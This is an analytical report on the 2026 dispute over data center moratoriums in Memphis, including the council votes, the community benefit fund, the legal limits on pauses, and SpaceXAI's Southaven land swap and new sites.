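Kelly Lomax, an executive at the Memphis company Dunavant Enterprises, made a narrower objection in *We can have data centers while also protecting Memphis and Memphians* (Lomax, 2026). She accepted that some residents "feel unheard" but wrote that a blanket moratorium would stop new construction jobs and growth in the tax base, while leaving "the plants already running exactly where they are".

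Lomax was right that the pause would not have reduced the noise from Southaven or the water use at Colossus 1, which were already running. Protect Our Aquifer did not dispute this, but replied that the pause was meant to govern later projects. New zoning rules would have the same limitation, since they usually apply only to new buildings. To change how the existing data centers operate, the city would need rules on ongoing operations, such as noise limits, or an agreement with the company.

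Under the city's Community Benefit Ordinance, a quarter of the tax revenue from Colossus 1 goes to neighborhoods within five miles. The first round was about $3.3 million for fiscal year 2026, divided among nine proposed projects, according to West Kentucky Star's *Memphis rejects data center moratorium in favor of 135-day review*. If that amount is the neighborhoods' quarter, the city collected around $13 million.

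The council had the spending plan on its agenda for August 18, the day of the first vote on the pause. The Memphis Flyer listed these items:

| Purpose | Amount proposed in August |
|---|---|
| Home repairs | $1.4 million |
| Neighborhood cleanup | $500,000 |
| Blight remediation | $300,000 |
| Environmental monitoring, including air quality | $100,000 |
| Air conditioners, fans, filters and air purifiers | $20,000 |

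These add up to $2.32 million, so roughly $1 million was for other projects. The city later raised the amount for home repairs. In November, Haslam (2026) reported in *$3.26 million in SpaceX AI data center revenue will be pumped back* that the first $2 million would go to a new repair program, with up to $25,000 for each low-income household. That would cover 80 homes if every household received the maximum.

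The money is substantial for those households, and supporters of data centers can cite the fund as a benefit. But the fund is small compared with the business that produces it. At the full rate in their contracts, Anthropic pays SpaceX $3.3 million for computing capacity about every two hours.

The fund is also a weaker argument against a pause than it first appears. Minihard and the data centers already in operation would have kept paying taxes during the year. The pause would have delayed revenue only from projects that did not yet have permits, and the city would have lost that revenue only if those companies went elsewhere.

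It is unclear whether taxes from Macrohard and Minihard will also go into the fund, since reports of the first round mention only Colossus 1. Minihard is nearly eight miles from Colossus 1, so its closest neighbors live outside the area the first round serves, although they have the most reason of any Memphis residents to care about further building on Tulane Road.

### Rules instead of a pause

Mayor Paul Young called for new rules in his newspaper column on August 13, five days before the first vote. He wanted Memphis to support major investment and keep residents' trust. A pause would give the city time to write the rules, but the city could also write them without one, so his column does not amount to an endorsement of the ordinance.

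Spinosa favored the direct route. On September 1 he presented a framework to the council's planning and zoning committee that covered environmental compliance, protecting utility customers from infrastructure costs, water security, protection for residents, local economic participation and permanent jobs. He compared the growth of data centers to a space race and said Memphis did not have to reject them or accept a company's terms. He called the framework "a first step."

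Jeff Warren's more specific plan would have banned data centers that evaporate large amounts of water for cooling or withdraw large amounts from local sources. It also included public disclosure and penalties. "We don't want to be a data center desert," he said.

Neither plan was well suited to the concerns that Minihard raised. Warren's ban might have kept out a new building with evaporative cooling towers like those at Colossus 1. But satellite images suggest that Minihard relies on dry coolers, so the ban probably wouldn't have stopped it. Spinosa's framework covered emissions, but the turbines that power Tulane Road are in Mississippi, beyond the city's authority. A rule on where data centers may be located or when companies must disclose them would have been more relevant.

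Cooper-Sutton objected that the proposals did not address the placement of data centers in Black communities. She said she and a county commissioner, Erika Sugarmon, had been working on another framework, but that the council had told her she could not move it forward. During public comment, the community organizer Amber Sherman accused the council of trying to appease businesses and donors. Sherman said residents had asked for a clear moratorium and Spinosa had answered with a framework "that we didn't ask for".

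The dispute was partly about timing. Allan Wade, the council's attorney, told members that the pause would give them time to develop a framework like Spinosa's. He added that Spinosa's proposal could "move the ball down the road faster than a year", and that the city would no longer need a moratorium once rules were in place. Spinosa's supporters could see this as an advantage, because good rules would arrive sooner and the city would lose less investment.

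Critics saw a risk in the same remark. Word In Black's *Memphis May Pause Its AI Boom Then Start It Right Back Up* (2026) reported that new regulations could make the moratorium moot and open the way to more data centers in vulnerable communities. It attributed both claims to Wade, whose comments quoted in the Memphis Flyer support only the first. The second is a reasonable prediction if the rules are weak. A council under pressure to end the pause could quickly adopt general principles and postpone difficult questions such as distance from homes.

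### Legal limits and other Tennessee pauses

"You can't continue a moratorium indefinitely," Wade also said on September 1, according to the Memphis Flyer. A city can justify a moratorium while it writes rules, but that justification ends when the rules take effect or the city stops making progress on them. After that, the moratorium works as a ban, which owners can challenge as an unlawful restriction on their property.

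That limit is a bigger problem for a long or repeatedly extended pause than for a one-year pause with a defined task. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that a 32-month building freeze around Lake Tahoe did not automatically require the government to compensate landowners. It also suggested that moratoriums longer than one year might deserve "special skepticism". The Memphis proposal, at exactly one year, would have been easier to defend if the council had also set deadlines for the new rules.

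White's question about litigation was more pressing because Nashville had already been sued. DC Blox, a data center company, had wanted to build near the Nashville Zoo and Fisk University. Nashville's council rejected the plan, passed laws against data centers near sensitive places such as zoos, and used eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use, to secure an option on the land. The Memphis Flyer reported that the company sued in federal court, claiming that the city's moratorium and other measures unlawfully targeted it.

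Memphis would have been less exposed to such a claim because its ordinance applied to every new data center, exempted SpaceXAI's existing ones and did not involve taking land. SpaceXAI could have quoted Smiley's statement that its fourth building had prompted him to act, but it would have found it harder to show harm if the city had let it finish that building.

Nashville's pause also had a clearer end point than the reported terms of the Memphis one. It covered zoning, building and grading permits until November 1, 2026, or until new regulations took effect, according to an email from Nashville council member Cortese to constituents. The reason for the pause was similar too, since Nashville's zoning code did not define data centers.

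Knoxville approved a one-year pause on large data centers on July 7, and Knox, Warren and Coffee counties had also paused permits. Knoxville had no pending proposals, and the City of Knoxville's *City Council Approves North Waterfront Plan, Data Center Moratorium* described the measure as "a proactive step". Memphis, by contrast, was acting after a company had built or bought three data centers within the city's limits.

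The state could still have overruled local governments. State Senator Heidi Campbell, a Nashville Democrat, said in August that she would introduce a bill to guarantee them the power to approve or reject data centers. She was responding to concern that the Tennessee General Assembly might restrict local regulation.

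## The October votes and what has been built since

The Memphis City Council never adopted the one-year pause. On October 20, 2026, an 18-month pause failed on a 6–6 tie, and the council passed a 135-day halt instead. Neither measure threatened Minihard, which already had its building permit. SpaceXAI's next two local data centers are in Southaven, where Memphis ordinances don't apply.

### The canceled meeting of October 6

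The ordinance was the first of more than 30 items on the council's October 6 agenda. Members postponed the vote, and police and City Hall security then cleared the chamber, according to the Daily Memphian's *Anger erupts at City Hall as data center pause vote pushed*. The council did not get to the other items. CNN's *After a city council meeting on data centers devolved into chaos* (Gainor, 2026) described protests, calls to police and a fist fight.

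Baxtel reported more than 100 protesters and counted this as the second delay of the moratorium vote. The first probably came in September, since the second reading was on September 1 and the third could have followed two weeks later. The Memphis Flyer's *Organizers, City Leaders, and Residents React To Delayed Data Center Moratorium Vote* (2026) gives the new date as October 20.

The final vote therefore came five weeks after the earliest likely date, and Minihard's planned opening fell within those weeks. The Commercial Appeal, the city's daily newspaper, listed it as under construction on September 4. Musk expected its first chips to start running around the beginning of October, so by October 20 there was probably little left for a pause to delay.

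### The tie and the shorter halt

A large crowd came to the chamber on October 20 to support the 18-month moratorium. Johnathan Isom, cofounder of the community service group Young Minds United, told the council that residents wanted it "not to stop progress, but to give our city time to study the risks", West Kentucky Star reported. The proceedings lasted five and a half hours, according to Baxtel.

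The moratorium needed a majority, so the 6-6 tie defeated it. The council has 13 members, but only 12 votes were counted, so one more yes would have passed it. All 13 members, including the six who voted no in October, had voted for the one-year version on first reading in August.

The 135-day halt passed 7–5. If the same 12 members voted both times, at least one supporter of the long moratorium also voted for the halt, because only six members opposed the long moratorium. Some of the five who voted against the halt may have thought it too weak, and others may have wanted no pause at all.

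"The only thing that we can do is land use," council member Rhonda Logan said, according to West Kentucky Star. She thought Musk could come to Memphis only because the land he bought was already zoned industrial. This matches how the company got permission for Minihard, and it explains why the council tied the halt to a review of zoning and other rules. Without that review, industrial land would have been open to the next data center as soon as the pause expired.

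### One year, 18 months or indefinite

News reports differ on the length of the failed moratorium. On the morning of the vote, Gainor described a pause of up to a year. That night, Gainor and Reiss (2026) reported 18 months in *Memphis leaders reject contentious 18-month pause on new data center development*, and West Kentucky Star and Baxtel later gave the same figure. CBS News' *Memphis fails to pass 1-year data center moratorium*, also published that night, gave one year, as did Building Design+Construction's *Memphis opts for short-term data center pause instead of one-year moratorium* (2026) almost two weeks later.

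Members most likely lengthened the ordinance at the October 20 meeting or shortly before it. Baxtel was still describing a 12-month proposal in mid-October, and CNN changed its description within a day. The outlets that reported one year probably took the figure from the version that had passed the first two readings.

The Daily Memphian's *City Council votes down data center pause* called the defeated proposal "indefinite", which fits neither number. The council's attorney, Allan Wade, had warned members in September that they could not keep a moratorium going indefinitely, so they probably didn't vote on one with no end date. The word may refer to a provision for extending the pause, or it may just be imprecise. Eighteen months is the best-supported length for the proposed pause.

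The extra six months carried some legal risk because they extended the proposed pause beyond one year, and *Tahoe-Sierra* suggests that courts may be more skeptical of pauses longer than that. It is not known whether this lost the ordinance the deciding vote.

### When the halt ends

Counted from October 20, the 135 days end on March 4, 2027. The rejected moratorium would have lasted roughly four times as long, until about April 20, 2028.

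March 4 is a better estimate than April 1 for the end of the halt, because West Kentucky Star reported that the council had passed the ordinance, not just advanced it. The March date assumes that the halt took effect on the night of the vote. Memphis ordinances normally need three readings, however, and the Daily Memphian's *How the City Council voted on data centers* describes the two measures as proposals. If the shorter one was a new ordinance on its first reading, it would have needed two more votes. At the usual two-week pace, it would have passed on November 17 and would expire around April 1.

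Baxtel also reported a 90-day review of "digital infrastructure projects". If it began on October 20, it is due to end on January 18, 2027, 45 days before the halt does. That is a tight schedule for changing the zoning code, which requires two public hearings and three readings two weeks apart. The readings take four weeks, which would leave staff about 17 days for everything else unless they start drafting before the review ends.

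The council could extend the halt if the rules are late, but that would require a majority, and a longer pause failed to get one in October.

### Minihard and the company's other land in Memphis

The halt barely affects Minihard. SpaceXAI had its permit by the summer, and Knuhtsen and colleagues reported on November 3 that construction was complete. The company can install chips, connect power and operate the building without a new data center approval. The permit for a 131,040-square-foot expansion was already on record in June, so that work can probably go ahead too.

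It is less clear whether the shorter measure covers new outdoor equipment. The August ordinance expressly covered cooling systems, substations and batteries, but reports of the shorter measure don't include its definition of a data center. If the definition is the same, SpaceXAI might have to wait until March for permits to add more equipment at Tulane Road.

During the halt, SpaceXAI could not get another data center approved inside the city, including on the large property it owns around Minihard and Macrohard and on its other 217 acres at Colossus 1. The effect is modest because the halt is shorter than the roughly five months it took to build Minihard. The company could prepare its plans during the winter and apply in March, under the old rules if the council has not replaced them.

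Accounts also differ on what would happen to applications already on file. West Kentucky Star described a halt on data center approvals, which would freeze pending applications. Baxtel described a pause on new applications, which would let staff finish reviewing the old ones. The difference matters more to other developers than to SpaceXAI, whose announced projects are all elsewhere. According to Baxtel, a company called 5C is turning the former headquarters of Fred's, a discount store chain, into a data center about six miles from Minihard. Whether the halt affects that project depends on which permits 5C already had.

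### The review, the courts and the state

By December 5, the review was 46 days old, a little past its halfway point. The city does not appear to have published any findings or draft rules by then. The plans that Philip Spinosa and Jeff Warren presented in September are the most developed starting points, but neither dealt with the location of data centers, which Logan said was within the council's power.

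No lawsuit against the Memphis halt is known. Janika White had asked about the risk of one in August, and a ruling in Nashville has since reduced that risk somewhat. West Kentucky Star reported in October that US District Judge Eli Richardson had dismissed a DC Blox subsidiary's suit over Nashville's moratorium and use of eminent domain. The company said it would amend its complaint. Because the dismissal leaves room for a new complaint, it doesn't settle whether such pauses are lawful. Memphis has a stronger position than Nashville because it did not try to take anyone's land.

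West Kentucky Star gave December 1 as the end of Nashville's moratorium, a month later than the date in council member Cortese's email to constituents. Writing rules apparently took Nashville longer than planned, and the same may happen in Memphis.

The Tennessee legislature's next regular session begins in January 2027. State Senator Heidi Campbell has promised a bill to protect local control of data centers. That bill, or one to restrict local control, could come up while the Memphis halt is still in force.

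### The Southaven land swap

On September 1, the day of the Memphis ordinance's second reading, Southaven's mayor and Board of Aldermen approved the design of another SpaceXAI data center. The site is 51 acres at 8425 Tulane Road, across from the company's power plant. Strebig (2026) reported the details in the Commercial Appeal article *SpaceXAI and Southaven agree to $40M land swap*.

Southaven had owned the land and used it for police and fire training. The city gave it to SpaceX's subsidiary MZX Tech in exchange for a 69-acre property on Swinnea Road and $40 million toward new city buildings. The new property is 18 acres larger, though the city has to replace what it lost. "They made an offer the city couldn't really refuse," Alderman Charlie Hoots told Strebig.

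Whitney Choat-Cook, the city's planning and development director, described the project as a "data storage facility" of about 660,000 square feet, just over twice the floor area of Minihard. The planning commission had approved the site plans unanimously. The aldermen then passed two resolutions, one approving the design and one combining two parcels of land.

Hoots cast the only vote against the design. He worried about the temporary turbines at the power plant and the extra time the state had given the company to remove them. He complained that the company had a lot going on and that "nothing is finished". He also wanted the city to have its own data center rules, because without them it had no control.

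He had a point, even though the board had just voted. The aldermen could review the design, but Southaven's code already allowed a data center there, because its industrial zoning permits storage warehouses and counts "data storage" as a kind of storage. An AI data center mainly does computing, and its power and cooling needs are very different from a warehouse's. Venard Asongayi, the planning director of nearby Olive Branch, Mississippi, criticized how both Southaven's and Memphis's codes classify warehouses and industrial zones. Olive Branch passed its own restrictions on data centers on August 18, the same day the Memphis council first voted on a pause.

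The swap is weak evidence that the Memphis proposal led SpaceXAI to move across the state line. Smiley and his colleagues introduced their ordinance only two weeks before the Southaven vote, and a land swap, a site plan and a planning commission review would normally take longer. The company also had a power plant and a data center in Southaven already.

### Gun Range and Spam

In early November, Musk announced two data center sites in Southaven, which he called Gun Range and Spam. Baxtel reported that the nicknames refer to what was there before, and that the sites would together hold about 420,000 GB300s and be operating by the end of the year. The Daily Memphian reported that Musk had confirmed two additional sites near Macrohard.

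Gun Range is very probably the 51-acre property from the land swap, because police had trained on that property and Knuhtsen and colleagues describe Gun Range as a newly purchased plot just south of the state line. If the two are the same, Gun Range is the fifth data center on the list that Strebig published in September, and Spam is the sixth. Spam's location and earlier use are less clear.

SpaceXAI has not said how it will divide the chips. An even split would put 210,000 in Gun Range, or about 320 per 1,000 square feet. That would be less than half the density Musk described for Minihard, and closer to that of the converted warehouses. With 51 acres to use, the company has less reason to build upward.

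Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that Gun Range will take only about four months to build, a month less than Minihard. They had identified new sites at Colossus 2 by September 14, before any data halls had started to go up. Four months from that date would be mid-January 2027, slightly later than Musk's target. SpaceX has opened its earlier clusters in stages, so some chips could start on time even if the building is unfinished.

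These sites are part of a much larger expansion. Knuhtsen and colleagues counted 3.6 gigawatts under construction across SpaceX's sites in November. That month SpaceX confirmed that it was behind a proposed nine-building campus in Cochise County, Arizona, for which it had applied through an affiliate called Tombstone Resources. The campus could draw up to 6 gigawatts, according to Baxtel. A short halt in Memphis is therefore a small obstacle to SpaceX's plans, and the city has less bargaining power than the Greater Memphis Chamber suggested in August.

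### The stormwater permits

On October 22, two days after the Memphis vote, SpaceXAI disclosed a permit problem in Southaven. Mississippi environmental regulators say construction started at three of its sites there before the required stormwater permits were in place, Baxtel reported. Penalties could reach $6.1 million.

Builders generally need a stormwater permit before they clear a large site, because rain washes soil and pollutants from bare ground into streams. The permit requires measures such as silt fences and settling ponds. Clearing land without the permit can therefore cause harm even if the company gets it later, although Baxtel's summary mentions no damage.

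Baxtel called the disclosure an "admission", but by Baxtel's own description, the company only reported what regulators say. The summary does not name the three sites. Gun Range and Spam are obvious candidates because construction there was recent, but Macroharder and the power plant are also in Southaven. Minihard is outside Southaven, so this dispute does not involve it.

The maximum penalty is about 15 percent of the cash SpaceXAI agreed to pay in the land swap. SpaceXAI earns billions of dollars a year from a single large building, so a fine of that size would give it little reason to wait for a permit.

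### How officials learned of the two projects

Southaven's aldermen knew about the Tulane Road data center before it was built, but Smiley said he learned of Minihard from social media, when its construction was well advanced. The table compares the two projects.

| | Minihard, Memphis | 8425 Tulane Road, Southaven |
|---|---|---|
| How the company got the land | An affiliate bought it in 2025 | Swap with the city |
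| Vote by elected officials | None | Design and parcels approved September 1, 2026 |
| When they learned of it | After Musk's post of July 29, according to Smiley | By September 1 at the latest |
| Stage of construction at that point | Well advanced | No data hall yet standing |
| What the city received | Permit fees and ordinary taxes | 69 acres and $40 million, plus ordinary fees and taxes |

Much of the difference comes from who owned the land. SpaceXAI could not get the training ground without dealing with the city, just as it had needed the Memphis council's approval to buy city land for its water recycling plant. Southaven's aldermen must also approve the design of such a building. Memphis required nothing similar for Minihard, so the company could go straight to planning staff.

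The company was generally no more open in Mississippi. It had bought the Macroharder warehouse without announcing the purchase, and it had a nondisclosure agreement with an alderman. Even in September, the official description of the new building was a "data storage warehouse".

A Southaven-style vote would have solved only part of the problem Smiley described. Memphis council members would have known about Minihard before construction, and residents could have spoken at a public meeting. But if the zoning had still allowed data centers on industrial land, the council might have had no more power to refuse the building than Hoots believed his board had.
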